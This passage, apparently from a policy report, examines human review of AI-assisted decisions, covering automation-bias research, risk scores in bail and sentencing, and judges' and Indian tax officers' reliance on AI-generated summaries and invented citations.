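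Studies can exaggerate automation bias by testing the wrong people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used paid online workers on tasks they knew nothing about, such as guessing whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence of bias was much weaker or absent when experts did a task from their own job. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) similarly reports that people from the US Military Academy were less prone to automation bias than the general public. The medical trials show that expertise doesn't fully protect against it, but they also used invented cases or a simulated product. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out that this weakness runs across the field, since most experiments on oversight use artificial checking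 tasks and much of the remaining literature is conceptual.

### Human and machine together

A legislature may also want to know whether a human and a machine together do better than either alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, combined the results of 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations (researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium). But in the experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone.

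The same researchers had found this pattern before, mostly with older kinds of AI. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), they analysed 106 experiments and found that the combination trailed the better of the two by 0.23. The average conceals a large difference:

- Where the human alone was better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46.
- Where the AI alone was better, adding a human made the result worse than the AI's, by 0.54.

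In one set of experiments, people asked to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people scored 81%, the AI again 73%, and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. If so, human review works best on tasks people already do well, where an agency has the least reason to buy an AI system. In over 95% of the arrangements they studied in 2024, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is what most oversight rules require.

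Professionals show a similar pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Physicians with a language model scored 76%, those without it scored 74%, and the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced doctors but not specialists.

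The Los Angeles trial is a partial exception. The assistant alone was more accurate than unaided students on all seven requirements, but students using the assistant were slightly more accurate than the assistant alone on six. The difference was too small to rule out chance. If it is real, it is probably because the students could check the assistant's answers.

These averages call for some caution because the experiments differ greatly, and only 171 of the 1,955 results in the 2026 analysis include a comparison with the AI alone. AI agents also found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work. Review also has purposes other than improving average accuracy. An officer whose reviews make her office's decisions slightly less accurate overall might still stop an order that cites an invented judgment.

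### Judges and child-welfare staff

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers tested a risk score on real defendants. After an arrest there, a judge decides whether to require cash bail or accept a signature bond, which releases the person without a deposit. A formula called the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) uses age and criminal history to score the risk that the person will miss court or commit a crime, and a second formula turns the scores into a recommendation. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) explains that court staff gave the judge a printout of the scores and recommendation only if the case number was even, so the cases that came with a recommendation were chosen at random.

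Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed interim data on about 1,900 cases. The judge's decision differed from the formula's recommendation in 30.1% of cases without the printout and 24.5% with it, so the judge did not simply follow the formula. In most of the disagreements, the formula recommended cash bail and the judge accepted a signature bond.

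Seeing the recommendation did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Following it in every case would have made them worse, mainly because the formula recommended cash bail for too many people who would have committed no crime if released. This doesn't contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who simulated a different algorithm trained on past cases. The Dane County judge may have done better than the formula because the judge had other information, including the defendant's ties to the community. *Triage Score* (2026) describes a similar trial in four Utah counties where judges decided from electronic files alone, which lets researchers see everything the judge saw.

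Child welfare provides better evidence for human review. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years, and staff use the score when deciding which reports of neglect or abuse to investigate. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2020) examined what happened when some scores were wrong. Green says staff were able to override many of the errors, and he counts this as an exception to his general finding. The exception is important because these were employees doing their usual work. They also had the report, which presumably contained information that the score did not reflect.

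In the Los Angeles court, by contrast, Worledge and colleagues sampled 92 requests for default judgment and found six with defects serious enough for rejection, but the court rejected none of those six. Its staff had a caseload to get through, as did the Cigna doctors who reportedly rejected claims in seconds.

### The arithmetic of 10,000 cases

Human reviewers can introduce errors as well as correct them, and whether they improve the results overall depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose an AI system recommends an outcome in 10,000 benefit cases and gets 5% of them wrong. Officers who review every case catch 30% of the 500 errors, or 150, but also wrongly reverse 2% of the 9,500 correct recommendations, or 190.

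| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors that remain | 500 | 350 |
| Correct recommendations that officers reverse | 0 | 190 |
| Total wrong decisions | 500 | 540 |

The housing officers correct 150 errors and add 190, so the agency ends up with 40 more wrong decisions than it would have without the review. The review takes about 167 hours at one minute per case and 1,667 hours at ten minutes, which is more than a year's work for one officer.

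There are 19 correct recommendations for every wrong one, so officers reduce the total number of errors only if the share of errors they catch is more than 19 times the share of correct recommendations they reverse. If they reverse 2% of the correct recommendations, they must catch more than 38% of the errors. This is harder with a more accurate machine. At an error rate of 1%, only 100 of 10,000 recommendations would be wrong, and officers who reversed 2% of the 9,900 correct ones would add 198 errors, more than they could remove by catching all 100.

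Longer reviews are justified if officers use the time well. If ten minutes allowed them to catch 60% of the errors and wrongly reverse only 1% of the correct decisions, 295 wrong decisions would remain. Compared with the one-minute review, the agency would spend 1,500 extra hours to avoid 245 wrong decisions, or about six hours for each. That seems worthwhile if a wrong decision leaves a family without housing benefit for months. Nobody can tell in advance whether the extra nine minutes would have this effect, which is a good reason for the kind of trial Green proposes.

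Such reviews take a lot of time with real caseloads. Spending four minutes on each of 30,000 default judgments would take 2,000 hours a year. The research assistants who audited the Los Angeles cases spent 14.1 minutes on each, and at that pace the court would need 7,050 hours.

An agency could save time by reviewing only refusals. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 recommendations are refusals and contain 400 of the 500 errors. Officers with the original success rates would correct 120 errors and reverse 32 correct refusals, leaving 412 wrong decisions in total. The review would take a fifth of the time. The agency would miss the 100 people who receive a benefit by mistake, but those people do not need protection from the machine.

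The agency could also require a supervisor to approve each reversal. If she rejected half of the 190 mistaken reversals and accepted all the good ones, the total in the first example would fall from 540 to 445. But officers might then stop reversing anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. An agency that requires approval for reversals should therefore make agreeing with the machine take some effort too, for example by having officers cite the document that supports their agreement.

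### What makes review better

The evidence on whether giving reviewers more time helps is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention studies in which time pressure and complex tasks increased people's reliance on a machine. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias among pathologists, says that the findings on time pressure conflict and that the effect may depend on the task. Reviewers still need some minimum, since no one can read a bank statement in one second. Beyond that, how they use the time matters more. In workshops reported in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), people whose job was to oversee an AI system that graded tests mostly started grading the tests themselves, which is thorough but saves no work. Some then proposed concentrating on tests where the AI was more likely to be wrong or a mistake would matter more, such as those with no points, full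 points or a narrow fail.

Having something independent to check the output against probably helps reviewers most, though few trials isolate its effect. The Los Angeles result is the best evidence for citations. For harder judgements, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested ratings from other models. In the trial, 72 physicians judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1 available, and three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Some physicians also saw a note on ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings by models from three other companies or model families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher, although the true effect could plausibly be as small as 1.4 points. The trial doesn't separate the effects of the note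 and the signal, and the signal can't help where all the models make the same mistake.

An explanation of the machine's reasoning is a poor substitute for evidence. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2024 that explanations had no effect. In 2026 they found that people gained more from AI when it gave explanations, though they warn that this comparison is exploratory. An explanation may help when the reader can verify it and otherwise only make the output more persuasive, which would reconcile these findings.

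**Deciding first.** An officer who writes down her own decision before she sees the machine's can't simply adopt it. Green calls this promising and cites two experiments, one of them his own, in which such techniques improved the joint performance of people and machines. But the evidence comes from laboratories, and the method takes longer because the officer does the whole job herself, so it suits a finding of fraud better than 10,000 routine claims. An agency could use it on a random sample, which would also show how often its officers and its system disagree when neither influences the other.

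The medical trials did not test whether reviewers become more alert when they know that some of their files contain planted errors. They plausibly would, because a reviewer who has seen 200 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect a mistake in the next one. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) proposes checking more broadly whether reviewers have the time, evidence and authority to disagree, how good their overrides are, and whether they were actually able to change outcomes. The proposal has not been tested in a trial, but an agency that did none of this would have little idea whether its reviewers were catching errors.

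People may also check more carefully if they expect to answer for the result. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which social accountability reduced automation bias, and consider it especially relevant to judges and others whose decisions the public can see. A benefits officer whose refusals nobody reopens feels much less pressure to check carefully. Her agency could increase that pressure by having a colleague pick 20 of her files each month, including some where she agreed with the machine, and ask her to explain her decisions.

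## Judges who use AI

The rules on using AI are stricter for judges than for most officials, even though judges give reasons for almost every important decision, usually in public, and a higher court can overturn them. This is partly because the power to judge is personal. A law clerk can't decide a case in a judge's name the way a civil servant can decide in a minister's name under *Carltona*. *The right to a human judge*, an analysis by the South African law firm Webber Wentzel, points out that the country's constitution describes a judicial officer as a "woman or man" and requires that person to take an oath.

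A judge's reasons are part of the decision. A Wisconsin judge who imposes a sentence without explaining her reasoning has misused her discretion, whereas a tax assessment can be correct even if nobody explains it.

The parties are also entitled to an independent tribunal. If a judge follows a score, whoever designed the formula influences the result without appearing in court, where the parties could question them. Invented cases are also harder to catch when a judge cites them. The other side has a chance to expose a lawyer's invented case before the court rules, but neither side checks a judge's citations until the judgment is out.

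### A risk score at sentencing

The best-known ruling on a judge's use of an algorithm is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial program that compares a defendant with groups of past offenders and rates the risk of reoffending on three scales from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three.

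The report warned that the scores were not meant for deciding whether to imprison someone or how severely to sentence them, but the prosecutor cited them anyway. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and gave him two consecutive sentences totaling six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis argued that he couldn't check a score whose formula the developer, Northpointe, kept secret. He also objected that a score based on groups denied him an individual sentence, and that the program considered his sex. The court rejected all three arguments. It answered the secrecy argument by saying he could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the COMPAS report. One answer was that police had arrested him 12 times. If the true number had been ten, he could have pointed that out, but he could not have learned how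 much the two extra arrests had raised his score, or argued that they deserved less weight.

The court allowed judges to use the scores to divert low-risk offenders from prison, to assess whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community, and to set the conditions of supervision. A judge may not use them to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Even in decisions about supervision, a score may not be the determining factor, and the judge must explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

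These limits are hard to apply together. If a judge concludes, partly from a score, that a man would be dangerous in the community, the usual alternative is prison, so the score has helped to send him there. Chief Justice Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may "consider" COMPAS by weighing it with other factors but may not "rely" on it. That difference depends on the judge's reasoning, which a written judgment may not reveal.

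The court also required every sentencing report that contains COMPAS scores to list these limits and to give judges five cautions:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether the scores rate too many minority offenders as high-risk.
- The program uses a national sample, and nobody had yet validated it for Wisconsin.
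- Northpointe developed it for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, not for sentencing.

ProPublica's *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016) compares these cautions to warning labels. ProPublica's investigation, which the court cited, had found that COMPAS was far more likely to overstate the risk for black defendants than for white ones. Northpointe disputed the analysis.

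Such warnings may change little. A judge who reads that some studies have raised questions about race doesn't learn whether to treat a score of eight as a seven or a five. Loomis's judge did not know of the five cautions, but he had the warning about imprisonment in front of him and still mentioned the scores when he ruled out probation. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because he had given other reasons for it and had said afterwards that it would have been "exactly the same" without COMPAS. He may have been right, but a judge can't reliably know what he would have done without a score he has already seen. Finding out what difference a score makes requires an experiment like the Dane County bail trial, which withheld the score in randomly chosen cases.

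Justice Abrahamson agreed with the result but wanted judges to assess the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record in each case. A judge could do this with a standard paragraph, but a higher court would at least have something to review. She also complained that her own court did not understand COMPAS. The justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers how it worked and got few answers, yet the court had refused to let Northpointe file a brief.

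### Laws that reserve the decision to a judge

Legislatures have more often reserved the decision for a person than regulated the score, as Wisconsin's court did. The Code of Virginia's *Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2025), a chapter on criminal procedure, gives the judge or other official in charge every decision from pre-trial detention to parole, and forbids any such decision without a human decision-maker's involvement. According to VPAP (2025), which tracks Virginia politics, the bill that the state's lower house first passed instead barred using an AI tool's output as the "sole basis" for a decision. "Involvement" is arguably easier to satisfy, because a judge who reads a recommendation and agrees with it has been involved.

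Italy's 2025 law goes further, since it also leaves interpreting the law and weighing evidence to magistrates. A judge who let software assess whether a witness was lying would arguably break the Italian rule even if she wrote the whole judgment herself, though she would probably comply with Virginia's.

The preamble to the EU's AI Act is closer to the Virginian approach. It states that AI may support judges but not replace them, and that final decision-making must remain a human activity. A preamble helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. The binding part of the Act classifies AI that helps courts research and interpret facts and law as high-risk. The Act does not forbid such AI but subjects it to the oversight duties that begin in December 2027.

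China's Supreme People's Court issued a similar opinion in December 2022. Under it, AI may not decide in place of a judge, however advanced it becomes. Judges may use its output only as a reference, and they remain responsible for the judgment. Users may also decline AI assistance or stop using it at any time. This is a useful addition because a judge whose court expects her to follow the software has less independence in practice than the law gives her.

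### Policies and guidance

A judge could obey most of these laws by signing whatever the software produced, so courts have also issued more detailed rules about what judges may do before signing. In England and Wales, these rules are advisory. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) replaced a version issued six months earlier. Judges remain personally responsible for anything they issue in their name. According to *AI and the Judiciary*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin, the guidance describes AI as potentially helpful for summarising long texts and for administration, but warns against using it for legal research or analysis.

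Summarising and legal research are hard to separate, because a summary of the law is also legal research. Lord Justice Birss, the judiciary's lead judge for AI, had earlier said publicly that he found ChatGPT "jolly useful" for summarising an area of law while he was writing a judgment. His use was fairly safe because he verified the result.

The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 bars judges in the Indian state's district courts from using AI to reach findings or decide what relief to grant, and allows them to use only approved tools. Courts must record each use, and judges who break the rules can face disciplinary action. Brazil's National Council of Justice, in Resolution 615 of 2025, sorts courts' AI systems by risk and lets judges draft with generative AI if they supervise it and answer for the result. UNESCO's guidelines for courts contain 15 non-binding principles. They may matter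 most in countries without their own rules, such as South Africa, where the High Court in Johannesburg refers its temporary judges to the UNESCO and British guidelines.

The US federal courts are still working on a permanent policy on AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told the Senate that its interim guidance cautions judges against delegating "core judicial functions" to AI and recommends that they verify everything it produces.

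### Finding the law

Advice about AI does not always reach the person using it. In June 2025 a federal court in New Jersey published an opinion in a securities case, and in July a defence lawyer wrote to point out mistakes in it. Neals (2025), the judge in the case, explained that a law-student intern had used ChatGPT for research, although both the judge and the law school prohibited it. The court had then published an early draft by accident. Neals withdrew the opinion and put his ban in writing.

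According to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025), other judges and law professors thought the ban was a mistake and said courts had more to gain from embracing the technology. The scope of such a ban is also unclear. Neals himself notes that ordinary research tools now have AI built in, including the one his clerks use to check citations.

The High Court of South Africa's *FJL v TGO* (2026) involved a judge's own errors. A wealthy father had stopped paying his children's private school fees and wanted to move them to a public school. An acting (temporary) judge ordered the children to stay at their school while the father appealed. The father's lawyers then found that some citations in the judgment led to unrelated cases, and that some quotations came from other judgments. The judge had cited one case, "Lubbe v Volkswagon SA", in five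 paragraphs, but it did not exist. The judge had also credited some of the references to the mother's lawyer, who had never supplied them.

Two of the three appeal judges upheld the order because they thought it correct, and declined to discuss AI. Judge Opperman agreed with the result but wrote separately. She considered AI the most plausible explanation for the Lubbe case but made no finding, because nobody had yet heard the acting judge's side. She then decided the question again using real precedents and reached the same conclusion.

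A judge who reads each precedent before relying on it is still deciding the case, whether a person or an AI found the precedent. A judge who cites a case that doesn't exist can't have read it, but may still have decided the dispute by forming a view from the facts and adding the citations afterwards.

In *Pooja Ramesh Singh v. Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026), the Supreme Court of India considered a case in which an insolvency tribunal had relied on six supposed precedents. Three had citations that did not exist, and the tribunal had attached invented paragraphs to the other three, which were real. The bank said that its lawyers had not cited them and that the tribunal had found them through its own research. An appeal tribunal repeated the list without noticing the errors. The Supreme Court declared the ruling "no decision in the eyes of the law" and said that courts must set such rulings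 aside even if the false material had no bearing on the outcome.

This rule gives judges a strong reason to check, and an appeal court doesn't have to guess what the lower judge was thinking. But the party who won suffers for the judge's mistake. The bank, which may be right about its guarantee, had to start again 22 months after the tribunal's order. In Johannesburg the same rule would have reopened the decision about the children's school halfway through the school year. Opperman's approach is fairer to the parties when the appeal court has all the evidence it needs. If it doesn't, a new hearing is probably unavoidable.

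### Summarising the papers

In *VP Evans & Ors v The Commissioners for HMRC* (2025), the UK's First-tier Tribunal ruled on whether the tax authority had to hand over more documents in a dispute worth about £15 million. Judge Christopher McNall added a postscript saying that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat, on the judiciary's private system, mainly to summarise the documents before him. He said he had treated the summaries as a first draft, checked that they were accurate, and done no legal research with AI. "I am the decision-maker," he wrote. Irish Legal News' *UK tribunal judge uses AI to draft ruling* describes the decision as apparently the first of its kind published in the UK.

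McNall chose a suitable case, because both sides had argued entirely in writing and he did not have to judge anyone's honesty. But a summary can still affect the result by leaving out evidence. He said he doubted the tax authority's search partly because the taxpayers had eight documents from 2002 that were missing from the authority's list. A summary that omitted those documents would have contained no false statements, but it would have lacked some of the evidence for his conclusion. A judge can check a summary for errors by comparing each sentence with the source, but to find omissions she has to read the whole source, which takes most of the time the summary was supposed to save.

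### Drafting

Wingate (2025), a federal judge in Mississippi, reported that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" for a temporary restraining order. As in New Jersey, the court issued an early draft that had not gone through the usual review. Wingate replaced it three days later, after the defendants asked for corrections, and described its mistakes as a failure to confirm information, not errors in the core legal reasoning. But the original order took effect and bound people before it had received the review that was supposed to make it the judge's own.

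A second clerk now reviews each of Wingate's drafts, and staff attach a printed copy of every case cited, which is a crude but good way to check that the cases exist. In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Charles Grassley argued that judges can't excuse an error by blaming a clerk, just as lawyers can't excuse one by blaming a paralegal. Wingate seems to agree, since he says it is his job to make sure the cases he cites are accurate.

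Colombia's Constitutional Court examined a judge's use of ChatGPT in ruling T-323 of 2024. The judge, in Cartagena, had to decide whether an autistic child's family should be exempt from fees for medical care. He put legal questions to ChatGPT and included the answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had reached his decision before he consulted the chatbot and it had not replaced his reasoning. But the court said judges should be open about using AI and verify the output, and it told the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines.

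The order mattered because a judge who has already decided, like an officer who decides before she sees a recommendation, can't simply adopt the machine's answer. Writing also tests the decision, because judges sometimes change their minds when they can't write a convincing justification for the result they had in mind. A language model can write one for almost any result, so a judge who never drafts loses that test.

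### Weighing the evidence

In the other three tasks, a judge has something to check the output against. When she asks a model whom to believe, she can check the answer only against her own assessment, as with a risk score, and she may not have formed that assessment yet.

The South African case depended on such a question. The acting judge found that the father had deliberately brought about the crisis over his children's school. A model could usefully have listed the relevant events. For example, in October 2023, a month after he had fallen R162,252 behind with maintenance, the father proposed a trip to Europe with business-class flights costing R623,237. But deciding whether he engineered the crisis or was just disorganised means drawing a conclusion about his motives. A judge who took that conclusion from a model would have let the model decide the case, even if she had checked every figure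 and written the judgment herself.

Judges can also stop deciding at an earlier stage. A reasonable test is Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition, which requires that the result could have changed if the relevant facts or arguments had been different. A judge who reads only a summary fails this test for any argument the summary omits, and one who signs a draft without reading it fails for every fact and argument.

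British tribunals use a test that is easier to apply but also easier to cheat. McNall cites a ruling that it must be clear from a fair reading of a decision that the judge has "brought their own independent judgment to bear". A reader can tell whether a judge copied one side's submissions by comparing the texts, but the test works less well now that a model can produce pages that look like independent judgement.

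Opperman wrote that if she could have concluded that "the true decision maker was a machine", she would have found a breach of the father's constitutional right to have a court decide his case. The law firm Webber Wentzel believes this is the first such statement by a South African judge. The statement isn't binding, and the firm thinks the right would be almost impossible for litigants to enforce. Judges' deliberations are confidential, and courts presume that judges keep their oath unless there is cogent evidence to the contrary. Even with a dozen undisputed errors, Opperman could not establish whether the acting judge had used AI.

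### Whether judges should have to disclose their use of AI

Compulsory disclosure would solve part of that problem, since an appeal court could check the judge's account of how she used AI instead of having to reconstruct what she did. Guidelines that the Council of Europe adopted in December 2025 state that parties have a right to know which parts of a ruling generative AI helped with. According to press reports that Webber Wentzel cites, a draft South African policy, which is not public, would require judges to disclose any material contribution by generative AI to a court document, including which tool they used and what it contributed.

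Judges elsewhere have resisted a duty to disclose their use of AI. The guidance for England and Wales states that judges are not generally obliged to describe their preparatory work, and New Zealand's states explicitly that they need not disclose using a chatbot. American federal guidance only recommends that users consider whether to disclose. Webber Wentzel found no binding instrument anywhere that imposes a duty, although the Colombian ruling comes close, because it treats transparency about the use of AI as one of the principles judges should follow.

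The main argument against requiring judges to disclose their use of AI is that they have never had to disclose what their clerks contributed. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a clerk may misread a case but rarely invents one, and a judge who has worked with a clerk for a year knows roughly which parts of the clerk's work to check. A better argument is that a general duty would produce notices that readers ignore, since every judgment would carry the same sentence if every research tool contained AI. Losing parties might also appeal over trivial uses of AI, such as correcting punctuation.

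Both problems are smaller if the duty covers only uses that could have affected the outcome, such as summaries the judge relied on instead of the originals, drafts of the reasons, and any assessment of evidence. McNall did this in a postscript of a few paragraphs, which took him very little effort. From it, the taxpayers could learn what to look for if they suspected he had missed something.

Judges in Brazil may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to draft it, which spares the parties notice of every trivial use, but the court's internal system must automatically record the use for monitoring and auditing. An investigator therefore doesn't have to rely on the judge's memory or honesty. Such a record would have been useful in Johannesburg, where Opperman sent her judgment to the Legal Practice Council. The council regulates lawyers, keeps its power over an acting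 judge after the appointment ends, and must now find out how the Lubbe case got into the judgment. But a log covers only the court's own software, so it would not show that a judge had pasted the papers into a chatbot on her phone.

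## Tax officers who use AI, and older rules on signatures

Nearly every business and most adults receive decisions from a tax authority, whereas most people never receive a court judgment. India's Central Board of Indirect Taxes and Customs plans "faceless" assessments from April 2027 for nearly seven million payers of the goods and services tax (GST), which businesses charge on their sales, according to Business Today's *GST faceless assessment from April 2027* (2026). In a faceless assessment, the taxpayer and the officer deal with each other only online, so the taxpayer has little chance to notice whether the officer has read the papers. Tax experts welcomed the plan but asked for transparent hearings.

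A tax authority can often start collecting money without suing first. In India, it can freeze a taxpayer's bank account. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, the Supreme Court ruled in October 2025 that the authority can't keep the account frozen once the taxpayer has paid the 10% deposit for a GST appeal. On a demand for 10 million rupees, she must still pay one million before the appeal is heard. In the United States, courts generally presume that the tax authority's figure is correct, and the taxpayer has to prove it wrong.

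Supreme Court Observer's *When an AI hallucination enters an executive order* explains that Indian customs officers belong to the executive but act partly as judges (in a "quasi-judicial" role) when they decide liability and impose penalties, and must offer a hearing to anyone who asks for one. Unlike a judge, the officer works for the government, which is one of the parties.

Software is often involved in a tax case before an officer opens the file. Mondal (2026) reports in *Tax department turns to AI for sharper scrutiny, compliance* that India's tax department increasingly uses AI and information from several government databases to find anomalies. Ilyas (2026) reports in *AP’s AI-Led Gst Model Wins Praise at NCM Meet* that in the state of Andhra Pradesh, a matrix of 35 risk parameters classifies GST cases before they reach officers, and high-value cases go to senior committees. Choosing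 which returns to examine is different from deciding what somebody owes, but a high-risk label can still prejudice an officer. Suspicion of this kind helped ruin innocent families in the Dutch benefits scandal.

### Invented authorities in Indian tax orders

In October 2025, TaxHeal reported that the Bombay High Court had quashed an income-tax assessment over AI-generated case law. The taxpayer, KMG Wires, had declared about 31 million rupees of income, which the tax department raised to about 279 million in a faceless assessment. To justify part of the increase, the officer cited three court decisions that do not exist. The officer also wrote in the order that a supplier had not answered the department's questions, although the supplier had replied and sent invoices. The judges warned that people exercising quasi-judicial functions must cross-check what AI gives them, and sent the case back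 for a new notice and a hearing.

Overlooking the reply was arguably the worse fault. An officer who cites an invented case may still be right about the law, but he can't weigh evidence he doesn't know the department has.

*When Algorithms Meet Authority* (Vaz, 2025) reports a similar warning from the Delhi High Court, which cautioned tax officers against reproducing AI-generated or templated "judgments" and against basing GST demands on material that income-tax officers had seized in their own searches. Vaz attributes these remarks only to "recent GST writ proceedings", so they are weaker authority than the Bombay ruling. An officer who copies another department's conclusions, like one who copies a chatbot's, has not considered the case independently.

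In early 2026, the Gujarat High Court suspended a GST order against Marhabba Overseas. The tax department could not defend the order's AI-generated citations. A serving tax officer, writing about the case on TaxGuru, says that officers with hundreds of notices to handle see AI as a welcome relief. He also explains *application of mind*, the standard by which Indian courts judge such orders. An officer must personally consider the facts, evaluate the evidence, apply the law and reach a reasoned conclusion. If AI supplies the reasoning as well as the research, the officer is only signing the AI's conclusion.

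The Punjab and Haryana High Court went further on 7 July 2026, when it quashed a notice that tax officers in Amritsar had sent to a company, SRO India. Notices of this kind usually demand unpaid tax, interest or penalties. An annexure still contained the AI tool's suggestions for improving the draft, which the state's lawyer said someone had uploaded by accident. Bar and Bench's *P&H High Court sets aside GST notice which contained AI suggestions* reports that the judges quashed the notice because the officer had relied primarily on a tool that lacked "the requisite sanction in law". They allowed the authority to start again and apply its mind independently.

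One objection to this reasoning is that tax statutes don't mention word processors either, and nobody thinks officers need a special power to use one. The ruling makes more sense as an application of the old rule against delegation, since the statute gives the power to an officer and not to her software. But then the court needed to know how much of the reasoning came from the tool, and suggestions for improving a draft are poor evidence of that, because an officer who had studied the file for a day and written the notice herself might also ask a tool to improve her wording. And an officer who hadn't studied the file at all could have avoided this ruling by deleting the annexure.

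*Faiz Enterprise*, a Gujarat High Court case, concerned a state tax officer who had cited decisions that either did not exist or had nothing to do with the dispute. At a hearing on 13 August, the judges said he seemed to have relied "exclusively" on AI-generated case law. He then apologised unconditionally in an affidavit, explaining that he was an inexperienced probationary officer and had since attended training on using AI in drafting and adjudication (Thyagarajan). The court quashed his GST cancellation order and the appeal proceedings that followed it, according to LiveLaw's *AI-Generated Case Laws In Tax Order* (2026).

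On 18 August, five days after that hearing, the state's tax department issued instructions for all its adjudicating officers. The officers may use AI only for assistance, and they must verify the legal material it finds. The court copied the instructions into its judgment of 20 August and declared that violating them would be contempt of court.

That declaration turned an office circular into a court order, so an officer who disobeys it can go to prison. Under India's Contempt of Courts Act, however, disobedience is civil contempt only if it is wilful, so an officer who meant to check a citation and forgot would have a defence. The threat of prison may also lead officers to conceal their use of AI, which a court usually discovers only if they admit it or leave traces. Elish's warning about blaming the nearest human applies to the probationer who apologised. He was trained only after his mistake,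 so whoever let him decide cases with a tool he didn't understand deserves some of the blame.

The two High Courts now give officers in their states different guidance. An officer in Gujarat may use AI if she checks the results, but an officer in Punjab who relies on it for a notice risks having the notice set aside, even if every line is accurate. The Supreme Court's order of 2 September in the *Gadiya* customs case favours the Gujarat High Court's position. Justice Datta wrote that nobody could deny the use of AI to speed up decisions, but he compared it to training wheels and said it should not be given the pilot's seat.

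The customs officer in that case had penalised Gadiya for declaring natural diamonds as lab-grown ones. The penalty had already survived one review, in January, when the High Court dismissed Gadiya's appeal. The Supreme Court judges looked up each authority the officer had cited. Some didn't exist, some had false citations, and others were real judgments that did not support his point. Confirming that each cited case exists would not catch a false account of a real one. Supreme Court Observer notes that this is the hardest of these errors to catch, because the familiar name inspires confidence.

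The Supreme Court applied its rule that a single invented precedent invalidates a decision. The rule seems fairer here than in the insolvency case, because when a tax order is invalidated, the government usually loses the time, and its own officer made the mistake. The taxpayer still has to go through the proceedings again, and the next officer may impose the same penalty on Gadiya.

The Supreme Court's draft regulations on AI, published in June 2026, may not close this gap. They define "court" to include tribunals and some commissions, and make anyone who uses AI responsible for the resulting decision. But their committees supervise courts, tribunals and commissions, and Supreme Court Observer finds no equivalent body to supervise officers who decide cases inside a government department.

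### What the tax board requires

IANS's *CBDT issues eight circulars to clarify GST reforms rollout* (2026) reports that the indirect-tax board issued eight circulars dated 26 October 2026. One of them sets standards for GST notices and orders that apply whether or not an officer uses AI. According to Business Standard's *GST officers told to split multi-yr tax notices, substantiate fraud claims* (2026), a notice must set out the facts, the evidence, the legal provisions and the exact tax demanded, with a separate figure for each year. An order must answer the taxpayer's points and explain why the officer accepts or rejects them, and it is no longer enough to write "reply has been considered".

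The circular also bars officers from alleging fraud merely because tax is unpaid or two sets of figures don't match. The notice must contain specific evidence that the taxpayer intended to evade tax. This is probably the most useful requirement for officers who work from AI-generated flags. Suppose a trader's return shows 400,000 rupees less tax than her customers' records imply. GST law generally sets the penalty at 10% of the tax, or 40,000 rupees, if she made an honest mistake, and at the full 400,000 if she committed fraud. Software can find the mismatch, but the mismatch is the same in both cases, so the officer needs other evidence to allege fraud, such as a second set of invoices.

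Tax officers have a duty to answer the taxpayer's points, but a language model makes it easier to do so without thinking about them. It can expand "reply has been considered" into three pages that politely reject every argument.

*Algorithmic Justice In Tax Administration* (Verma, 2026) discusses the board's action of 26 October in connection with AI in GST adjudication and the confidentiality of taxpayers' data. Confidentiality is a separate concern from accuracy, because an officer who pastes a trader's accounts into a public chatbot may disclose them to an outside company even if she checks every word of the answer. India's GST statute restricts what officials may disclose.

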